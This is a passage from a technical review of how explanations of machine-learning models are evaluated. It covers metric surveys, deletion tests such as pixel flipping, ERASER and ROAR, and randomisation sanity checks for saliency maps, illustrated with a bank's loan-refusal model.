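The lists of papers under each test show the same preference. About 60 of the 361 papers compared explanations with answers people expected, such as a box drawn around the object in a photograph. Eighteen used artificial data built around a known rule, and seven applied the method to a model people could read. A paper could therefore report numbers instead of anecdotes and still measure only how sensible its explanations looked.

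### Sorting more than 400 metrics

Nauta and colleagues counted how authors evaluated explanations, while Dembinsky and colleagues collected evaluation metrics, including only those a computer can calculate without a user study. The final version of the Dembinsky review appeared in January 2026.

Dembinsky and colleagues searched three databases until January 2025 and found 673 articles, but only six of them contributed an original metric. They found most of the other metrics by following references from one paper to the next. They explain that metrics are difficult to find because researchers usually introduce them alongside a new explanation method and have no shared vocabulary for them. Introducing the two together also means that researchers often test their own method with a metric they designed. Altogether, Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 articles, screened 866 in full and included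 362. These contained more than 400 metrics, many of them minor variants, which they merged into 41 groups.

They describe the groups by seven desired properties:

- **Parsimony** means that explanations are concise. Five groups directly target it.
- **Plausibility** means that explanations fit human expectations. Twelve groups target it.
- **Coverage** means that the method returns an explanation for every case. Two groups target it.
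- **Fidelity** is their word for faithfulness, and it combines the correctness and completeness of the Co-12 list. Eighteen groups target it directly, and three more do so partially.
- **Continuity** means that similar cases receive similar explanations, even if someone tries to manipulate them. Six groups target it.
- **Consistency** means that repeating the procedure on the same case gives the same result. Two groups target it.
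- **Efficiency** means that the method is fast and works for many models. One group, execution time, targets it.

A few groups of metrics count towards two properties. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out controllability and composition, which they consider matters of presentation that a computer cannot readily measure. They treat faithfulness as the foundation, since an unfaithful explanation could be arbitrary. They also point out that one strong metric may capture a property better than many weak ones, so a large number of metrics does not mean that researchers measure faithfulness well.

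The groups also differ in how far a test depends on the model and the data, or interferes with them.

| Level | What the test requires | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The explanation and the input | 13 | Count the rules in the explanation |
| II | The model's outputs or internal activity | 13 | Compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's |
| III | Changes to the input | 7 | Alter an application slightly and see whether the explanation stays similar |
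| IV | Changes to the model | 6 | Randomise the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes |
| V | Special data or a special model | 2 | Compare the explanation with the known rule behind artificial data |

A bank can use levels I to III to test the explanation of a particular refusal. Levels IV and V involve a changed model or a special set-up, so their results apply to the explanation method in general. Only four of the 18 groups that target faithfulness apply to feature attributions and stay within the first three levels, which leaves the bank with few options. One of these tests whether the scores differ significantly from random or naive ones, which is a low bar. The most common of the four, with 75 references, alters features in the order the explanation ranks them and records how the output changes.

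### The most common test needs an answer key

The metrics in the largest of the 41 groups compare explanations with a known answer. That group has 119 references, while half of the groups have five or fewer, including eight with only one. The references are papers that proposed a metric or a variant of one, so the counts don't measure how often researchers use each metric.

The 119 papers obtain their known answers in two ways. In 69 of them, the answers come from people, or from existing labels that stand in for human judgement. One popular test of this kind, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring point on a heat map falls inside the region that an annotator marked. A map that always points to the centre of the picture can do well, because the object is often there, while a map that faithfully shows a model's reliance on the background does badly. Dembinsky and colleagues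 therefore classify these comparisons as tests of plausibility.

The remaining 50 papers use artificial data in which a known rule determines the label, so these comparisons can test faithfulness, assuming the model learned that rule. Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting the model's accuracy as a check, because a model with near-perfect accuracy has probably learned the rule. However, some artificial data sets allow a model to reach the right label in more than one way. For a lending model trained on real applications, nobody knows such a rule, so the bank has to assume that an explanation method that succeeds on artificial data will also work on its model.

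### One name, different measurements

Two papers can report a score under the same name and measure different things. "Fidelity" is the most troublesome case. Nauta and colleagues follow Guidotti and colleagues in using it for agreement between outputs. They note that such agreement does not establish correctness, citing a theoretical result by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier one can construct another with the same outputs on all the data but arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" for faithfulness in general and count agreement between outputs as one way of measuring it. They add a separate group of metrics for comparing the internal reasoning of the two models, but it has only three references, against 34 for comparing outputs.

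Their group called "sufficiency" contains two different tests. In one, researchers train a second model to reconstruct the black box's internal activity from the explanation and measure how well it then predicts. In the other, they find all cases with the same explanation and count how many also received the same output. In the earlier example where income and postcode coincide, explaining every refusal with "lives in that district" would get a perfect score on the second test, although the model ignores postcodes.

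Counterfactuals have a similar problem. Researchers agree that the suggested change should be small, but some measure the distance between the old and new inputs and others count the features that change. An applicant might reverse a refusal by earning £15,000 more, or by earning £3,000 more and repaying £2,000 of debt. The first option changes one feature instead of two but involves more money. A method's ranking can therefore depend on which measure its authors report.

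### Scores without a pass mark

Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing scores with those of random or naive explanations, since researchers generally know whether a higher or lower score is better. This comparison can expose a useless method, but a bank cannot use it to determine whether an explanation that beats a random one is accurate enough to send to an applicant.

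A high score can also be easy to obtain. A method that names the same concept for every input would be perfectly consistent, continuous and concise, but it would reveal almost nothing about the model. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded one published metric because it gives a saliency map a higher score for resembling the original image, so returning the image itself would score well. They also warn about methods that optimise a metric while producing the explanation. Many counterfactual methods search for the closest input with a different outcome, so closeness is weak evidence that the result is good. Stefanowski observes that papers introducing new counterfactual methods generally report better results than earlier methods on selected metrics, and that many of the metrics conflict.

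Combining several scores into one still requires someone to decide how much each property should count. Researchers have proposed weighted sums and other averages, but Dembinsky and colleagues find no agreement on which to use.

### The gap for written explanations

The metrics mostly suit feature attributions and examples, including counterfactuals. Of the 41 groups, 25 apply to each of these two types, though for examples ten of the 25 are only potential uses. Dembinsky and colleagues found documented use of only two groups for explanations in natural language.

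One measures continuity by checking whether similar inputs lead to similar explanations. The other compares the text with a reference explanation, often by counting the words and phrases they share. The papers listed for this comparison all rely on human-annotated data. If the bank's system wrote "Your income is low in relation to your existing debts" and a loan officer had written much the same, the score would be high even if the model had used the postcode. As researchers have applied them to text, neither test shows whether the text is faithful.

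Dembinsky and colleagues believe that researchers could adapt another 15 groups to written explanations, including the tests that randomise a model's parameters, but have not tried this themselves. Their review may also have missed some of the newest papers, because it relied on following references backwards. The shortage is still notable because written explanations are the type most people now receive from AI systems.

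### Practice in 2026

Stefanowski describes current practice much as Doshi-Velez and Kim did nine years earlier. He writes that researchers keep introducing new methods but do too little to assess their usefulness, and that computed proxies dominate the literature. He considers comparative studies too few and the range of measures they cover too narrow. He compares the situation to earlier research on classification, which the statistician David Hand described as an "illusion of progress".

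This is an expert's judgement rather than a new count. Stefanowski supports it partly with a finding that only 5 percent of 381 papers focused on evaluation. That figure appears to come from Adadi and Berrada's survey of papers up to 2018. The count by Nauta and colleagues is more detailed but stops in 2020, so neither can show how much practice has changed since.

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues gives researchers many more tests but no agreed way to choose among them. They advise using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings, and prioritizing faithfulness when in doubt. They did not test the metrics against each other, so their review does not show which ones tend to agree or which to trust when they conflict.

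## Deletion tests: removing the features an explanation calls important

One of the most common ways to check an explanation is to remove the features it ranks highest and run the model again. If income was the main reason for a refused loan, blanking out the income should change the model's score more than blanking out the postcode. Much of the test's appeal is that it requires only the ability to run the model, not a known correct explanation. However, its results have turned out to be harder to interpret than expected.

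### Pixel flipping, step by step

The test began with black-and-white images, where researchers switched the most important pixels from one colour to the other, hence the name pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs:

1. Compute a heat map for the class the network predicts, and rank the regions of the image from the highest score to the lowest.
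2. Replace the top region, a square of 9 by 9 pixels, with random colours.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record its score for the original class.
4. Continue with the next region, leaving the earlier ones destroyed, until 100 regions (15.7 percent of the image) are gone.
5. Plot the score against the number of regions removed. The faster it falls, the better the heat map has identified what the network relied on.

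The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, condenses the plot into one number:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the total number of removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. Suppose two removals lower a score from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.3. The drops from the starting value are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so the AOPC is 0.33. If the removals chosen by another heat map lower the score from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.3, the final score is the same but the AOPC is only 0.23, because that heat map ranked the more important region second.

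Samek and colleagues compared gradient saliency, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Deconvolution projects a network's activity back onto the image. LRP divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn, working back to the pixels. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. On one collection, gradient saliency did worse than removing regions in random order.

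All five researchers had also helped develop LRP. They argue that the test does not favour it, because the test does not use the principle by which LRP divides the score. They also found that the lead over random order was much larger for photographs of single objects than for cluttered scenes, where almost every region contains some evidence. AOPC values are therefore hard to compare across data sets, and no particular value marks a good heat map.

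### Enough, or necessary?

For text, researchers delete words instead of pixels. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. This allowed them to measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with the marked passages. To measure faithfulness, they used two deletion tests:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

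$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the full text $x$, and $r$ is the set of words in the explanation. Comprehensiveness measures how much this probability falls when those words are deleted, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those words are kept, so a low value is good. Other researchers use "sufficiency" for different tests. If a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and average the results.

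These results are for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Attention refers to the weights a network gives to different words as it processes a text.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people's markings | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
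| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both deletion tests but ranked below attention and gradients on plausibility, or agreement with people. On a fact-checking dataset, attention did no better than random scores at sufficiency (0.122 for both) and barely better at comprehensiveness (0.037 against 0.034). LIME's lead deserves some caution because LIME scores words by deleting them and recording the output, a procedure that closely resembles the deletion tests themselves.

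The two tests can also contradict each other. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains word A or word B, and 0 otherwise. The text contains both, and the explanation is "A". Keeping only A leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, a perfect score. Deleting A also leaves the output at 1, because B is still there, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the same score as for a word that has no influence on the output.

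Both calculations are correct. A was enough for the output but not necessary for it, and "important" can mean either. The difference matters to a loan applicant. If a bank refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default, and an applicant has both, "low income" is a true reason for the refusal, but a pay rise alone would not reverse it. In the word example, the explanation "A and B" passes both tests, but it doesn't show that either word alone would have been enough.

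Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) give a similar example for images in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*. A network classified a picture correctly from the region highlighted by a heat map alone, and also from the rest of the picture alone. The deletion test gave the heat map a poor score, even though the highlighted region was one of two valid reasons for the classification. They also point out that such tests do little to penalise heat maps that mark too much of the picture. In another example, two heat maps received almost the same scores, although one marked about a quarter of the picture as important and the other nearly nine tenths.

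### Infidelity and the choice of what to delete

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which features an explanation selects. Many methods also return numbers, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test of the numbers themselves. They treat the scores as a prediction of how the output will change, and measure the error:

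$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a set the tester chooses. The term $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the change in output that the scores $\Phi$ predict, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual change. Lower infidelity is better.

In the example with two words, deleting either word changes nothing and deleting both lowers the output by 1. The best possible scores therefore depend on which deletions the tester tries:

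| Deletions tried | Scores for A and B with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0 and 0 |
| Both words together | Any two scores that add up to 1 |
| A, B, or both, equally often | ⅓ and ⅓ |

If the tester deletes only one word at a time, the explanation that scores best says neither word matters. If the tester always deletes both words together, explanations that assign all the importance to A, all to B, or half to each score equally well.

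Yeh and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. If the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If the tester removes whole features one at a time, it is occlusion, which scores each feature by how much the output drops when that feature alone is missing. A certain weighting over groups of features leads to Shapley values. Yeh and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it places several methods in one framework and makes it possible to design new ones. But it also means that the tester's choice of changes largely determines which explanation scores best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree with one another about how to rank two explanations.

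### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that removing features can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise does not resemble the training photographs, and a loan application with a large mortgage but an income set to zero may resemble nothing in the bank's records. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing information or the model's erratic behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs.

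Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They took a network that classified 76.7 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph, chosen at random, with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had survived, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

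There is little reason to expect the damage to affect all explanations equally, so it may change their ranking, which makes the problem more serious. One heat map may scatter its top pixels across the picture while another concentrates them in a block, and the two kinds of damage may affect a network's output very differently.

### Delete, then retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The tester uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. This training makes altered images familiar to the new network. If its accuracy on the altered test set is low, the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace.

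They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections: ImageNet (general photographs), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). For each ranking they deleted 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels, and trained five networks per setting to average out chance differences. They included a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which highlights edges, as controls. Neither uses any information about the network, so a useful explanation method should beat both.

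The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, after deleting the 90 percent of pixels ranked most important. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Guided Backprop is a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

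| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradients | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 69.8 | 64.5 | 82.9 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

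Three well-known methods did worse than random guessing. Hooker and colleagues write that this holds at every level of deletion, though in their full results Guided Backprop did slightly better than random when only 10 percent of the pixels were removed. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the other methods. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely spread pixels.

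Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels, deleting the rest and retraining. A good ranking should keep accuracy high. With 10 percent of the pixels kept on ImageNet, accuracy with VarGrad on gradients was 53.4 percent, below a random ranking (63.6) and plain gradients (67.6). Plain gradients also beat VarGrad on the other two datasets. They give this test less weight because it generally separates the methods less clearly. Even so, the method that was best at finding pixels necessary for the task was not the best at finding pixels sufficient for it, much as in the example with two words.

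### The retrained network is a different network

ROAR replaces one problem with another, because the explanations describe the original network but the accuracies come from retrained ones, which may have learned to use whatever information was left. In the earlier example where income and postcode coincide, "income" is the correct explanation. If the tester deletes income and retrains, the new model will learn to use postcode and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation appears worthless. Deleting postcode, which the original model ignored, gives the same result.

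Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they test several levels of deletion partly to detect a sudden drop in accuracy. For models that ignore some inputs, they advise testers to remove those inputs before retraining. This is easy when the model is a short list of rules, but knowing which inputs a deep network ignores would already be a large part of explaining it. They consider the step unnecessary for deep networks because all features can contribute to the output, but some may still contribute very little.

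Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with artificial data. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained any signal about the label, fitted a linear model, and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but when they did, it held steady until they began deleting the four informative features. They conclude that retraining correctly exposed a bad ranking.

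But all 16 features also shared a source of noise. A linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the 12 features without signal because it can use them to cancel the noise in the other four. The test without retraining detected that the fitted model relied on these 12 features. ROAR correctly identified which features contain information about the label, but was less accurate about which features the original model used. Its result is useful to someone choosing measurements for a new model, but an applicant rejected by the original model needs to know which features that model used.

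ROAR also has two practical drawbacks. It scores an explanation method over a whole data set, so it cannot assess the explanation of a single prediction, and it takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues prepared 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each, about 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three training runs each, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too much computing.

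A further problem is that smooth heat maps appear to have an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, when tested with ROAR on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, so they blurred InputIBA's maps and repeated the test, and its result became similar to those of the other two. Blurring a map adds no information about the network. It probably helps because a network can infer a single missing pixel from its similar neighbours, but not a missing patch.

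Later tests try to keep inputs familiar without full retraining. ROAD, short for Remove And Debias, fills in deleted pixels from their neighbours, so the image looks more natural and the original network can process it. It therefore needs much less computation than ROAR, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both tests favour blurred maps. F-Fidelity deletes only part of the important or unimportant region at a time and can briefly train the network further to handle missing pixels. Singh and colleagues consider it more robust to unfamiliar inputs, but object that it still alters the network it is supposed to assess. So far, researchers must either run the original network on inputs it was not trained for or change the network by training it on such inputs.

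### Testing the tests

Without known correct explanations, nobody can check directly whether a deletion test measures faithfulness. Researchers can still check whether its results are consistent, which is necessary for validity but not sufficient. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed methods for checking consistency from psychology, where researchers have long had to assess questionnaires without directly observing the traits they are meant to measure.

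One study compared four explanation methods and an edge detector on a single network trained on CIFAR-10. Gradient × input ranked first when the most relevant pixels were deleted first and replaced with the average colour, but SHAP ranked first when the replacement colours were random. The study also deleted the least relevant pixels first, a test in which a good heat map should keep the network's score high for longer, and this almost reversed the ranking. The edge detector, which contains no information about the network, was then one of the two best methods, and gradient × input was last.

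Tomsett and colleagues can explain part of the reversal. Painting every pixel along an edge in the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible, so maps that highlight edges do badly when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first. The same maps give low scores to large areas of plain colour, which can be removed without much loss, so they do well when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. Both results depend on how the replacement colour interacts with the image as well as on how the network works.

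They then asked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means identical rankings for every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37.

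Low agreement between images makes a method's average score a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image. It does not prove that a test is faulty, since one method may really explain frogs better than trucks. The reversals are stronger evidence against the tests, because the network and the heat maps were the same each time. Tomsett and colleagues describe their results as an illustration from one small network, not a general verdict.

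Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested ten metrics on four image collections with a procedure called MetaQuantus. They first change the image or the network's weights too slightly to alter the prediction. A reliable metric should still give similar scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order (noise resilience). They then make a change large enough to alter the prediction, and the metric's scores should clearly differ (adversary reactivity). MetaQuantus averages the results into a final score from 0 to 1.

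None of the ten metrics came close to 1. On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored narrowly the highest, at 0.70, and Faithfulness Correlation scored the lowest, at 0.48. Faithfulness Correlation compares the total importance of random groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are removed. After the small changes, only about a third of the ranks it gave to three explanation methods stayed the same. Random shuffling would leave as many unchanged on average, so its rankings carried almost no stable information.

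Pixel flipping is therefore the more dependable of these two, but the procedure cannot establish that pixel flipping measures faithfulness. A metric based only on the network's confidence in its original prediction, with no use of the explanation, could also do well, since that confidence would barely move after a small change and would fall after a large one. Hedström and colleagues say they assess reliability because validity cannot be assessed without known answers.

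In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein and colleagues made a broader comparison of feature attributions using 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. In one set of results, Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, ranked from first to twelfth depending on the faithfulness metric. A developer could therefore pick a published metric to support calling it either the most faithful method or a mediocre one.

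### Deletion tests for language models

After each deletion, a tester can record a single score for a classifier, but has to compare whole distributions for a language model, which produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary at every step of an answer. Deleting words from a prompt also leaves broken sentences. Soft deletion, a recent approach, uses the importance scores as probabilities. To test sufficiency, it keeps a word with a score of 0.8 in 80 percent of the random copies and blanks it out in the rest. To test comprehensiveness, it blanks out that word in 80 percent of the copies and keeps it in the rest.

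*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in this approach. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but in the sufficiency test the first keeps three words on average and the second keeps one. The first will probably do better simply because the model sees more of the prompt.

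Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average share of words kept equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. The test then keeps the same expected number of words for every method, and the tester repeats it for different values of $\pi$. Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama and Mistral models, on classification and open-ended writing. Their own explanation method, Grad-ELLM, did well at comprehensiveness, but no method dominated at sufficiency.

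The correction removes an unfair advantage that earlier comparisons could have contained. It does less to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because each random copy still has some words blanked out completely. Huang and Chan also run a version that keeps the model's attention as it was for the full prompt, which helps separate the effect of the missing words from the effect of attention shifting to other words. However, this puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Retraining is hardly practical either, since ROAR would require a new language model for every explanation method at every level of deletion.

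## Randomisation tests: does the explanation change when the model is destroyed?

Deletion tests change the input and leave the model alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image the same, destroyed what the network had learned by randomising its weights, and compared the heat maps from before and after. If a bank replaced the learned numbers in its lending model with random ones and a refused applicant's explanation stayed the same, that explanation could not have described anything the model had learned from past loans.

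### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces a network's learned weights with random values. In the main version, Adebayo and colleagues start at the layer nearest the output and work back towards the image until every layer is random, computing a new heat map after each step. In a second version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as trained. They used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and two kinds of smaller network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They randomised Inception v3 in 17 steps.

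The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. Nothing in an image predicts its shuffled label, so the network has to memorise. The researchers ran this test on the digit and clothing images, training until the network got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right, although it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its heat maps with those of a normally trained network.

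They measured how similar two maps were using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. They calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once without. For photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. When they compared real heat maps with random noise, all four measures were close to zero.

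| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The map changes | The map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | The map changes | The map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | The signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible | The signs change, but the digit stays visible |

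GradCAM produces a coarse heat map by weighting the last convolutional layer's activity by its gradients. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradients and GradCAM pass, but that Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together, fail. However, GradCAM's result depends on the similarity measure. On SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

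Integrated Gradients and gradient × input are harder to classify because their results depend on whether testers keep the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation stays high without signs, even after several steps of randomisation, but with signs it drops to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. A viewer who sees only bright and dark pixels would therefore think that little had changed, although the signs showing which pixels counted for or against the prediction no longer match the original ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply in which Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of Integrated Gradients, argue that their method passes when testers keep the signs.

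### Why a map from a random network can look right

In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied Guided Backprop to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and then to a copy of the network with completely random weights. The two heat maps were virtually indistinguishable. Both traced the bones, where a doctor would also look, so a doctor could reasonably have taken either map as a sign that the network worked.

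An edge detector produces very similar pictures without using a network. Objects have outlines, so a map of the edges in a photograph resembles the object in it, whatever a network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues use a very small network to show how a heat map can come to trace edges. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights $w$ across a grey image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest to give an output $l(x)$. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

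$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. Inside an even area such as a clear sky, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. The pattern changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it. The edges therefore show up even if $w$ is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they do not prove it.

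Methods that multiply the gradient by the input reproduce the image for a simpler reason. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, and zero times any gradient is zero, so only the digit can receive a nonzero score. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the result.

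### What a failure shows and what a pass does not

A method that returns almost the same map for a trained network and one with random weights is unsuitable for explaining what the trained network learned or for finding its faults. The map may still reflect the network's architecture, since an untrained convolutional network already responds to some patterns more than others.

A pass shows at most that the map depends on the weights in some way. Suppose a method computes the gradient and then reverses the sign of every score, so that evidence for a prediction appears as evidence against it. Reversing the maps from both the trained and the randomised model leaves their rank correlation unchanged, so this method passes whenever the gradient does. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would also pass, without using the weights at all. Adebayo and colleagues call their tests sanity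 checks to run before using a method, and they describe the work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

Even a faithful method may fail a randomisation test, because two different models can depend on the same part of an image, and faithful maps for both should then look alike.

### Pictures with only one thing in them

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticise these tests on the grounds that trained and random networks may produce similar maps because of the images rather than the explanation method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks have to respond to the digit. ImageNet photographs also tend to show one centred object.

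They describe this as confounding. The choice of task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so a tester who wants to isolate the effect of training has to consider several tasks. If $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and model $M$, the effect they propose to measure is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

where $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the probability reflects how likely the image is to come from each task. The original test is the special case with only the usual task.

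They then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, Guided Backprop produced clearly different maps for this network and a random network. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify what had been added. Both networks reached 99 percent accuracy, and Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first and the added shape for the second. In the third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The map for the trained network covered only the espresso, while the map for a random network covered both.

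These results refute the strongest form of the original claim, that Guided Backprop is independent of the model. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, which would normally be weak, but Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks, so they knew which parts of the images the networks had to use. The practical problem with the X-rays remains, because a doctor has one network and one image of bones, and Guided Backprop returned the same map for that image whether or not the network had learned anything.

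Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer either gradients or Guided Backprop, since both pass once the tasks are varied. They suspect that sensitivity to the weights is too weak a requirement to separate existing methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the tests with other models. Binder and colleagues cite it as further evidence that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change.

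### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues started from the finding that deletion and randomisation tests rank explanation methods in roughly opposite orders. They ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replacing the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

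Part of the reason lies in how SSIM works. For a patch of the map before randomisation, $A$, and the same patch afterwards, $B$, one of its two factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. The factor is 1 for identical patches and close to zero for patches of unrelated noise, because their covariance is about zero. A factor close to zero counts as an excellent result. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance is not negative, no map can be expected to do better than one with zero covariance. Gradients in deep networks vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, so their good results may come partly from this noise and not from sensitivity to what the network learned.

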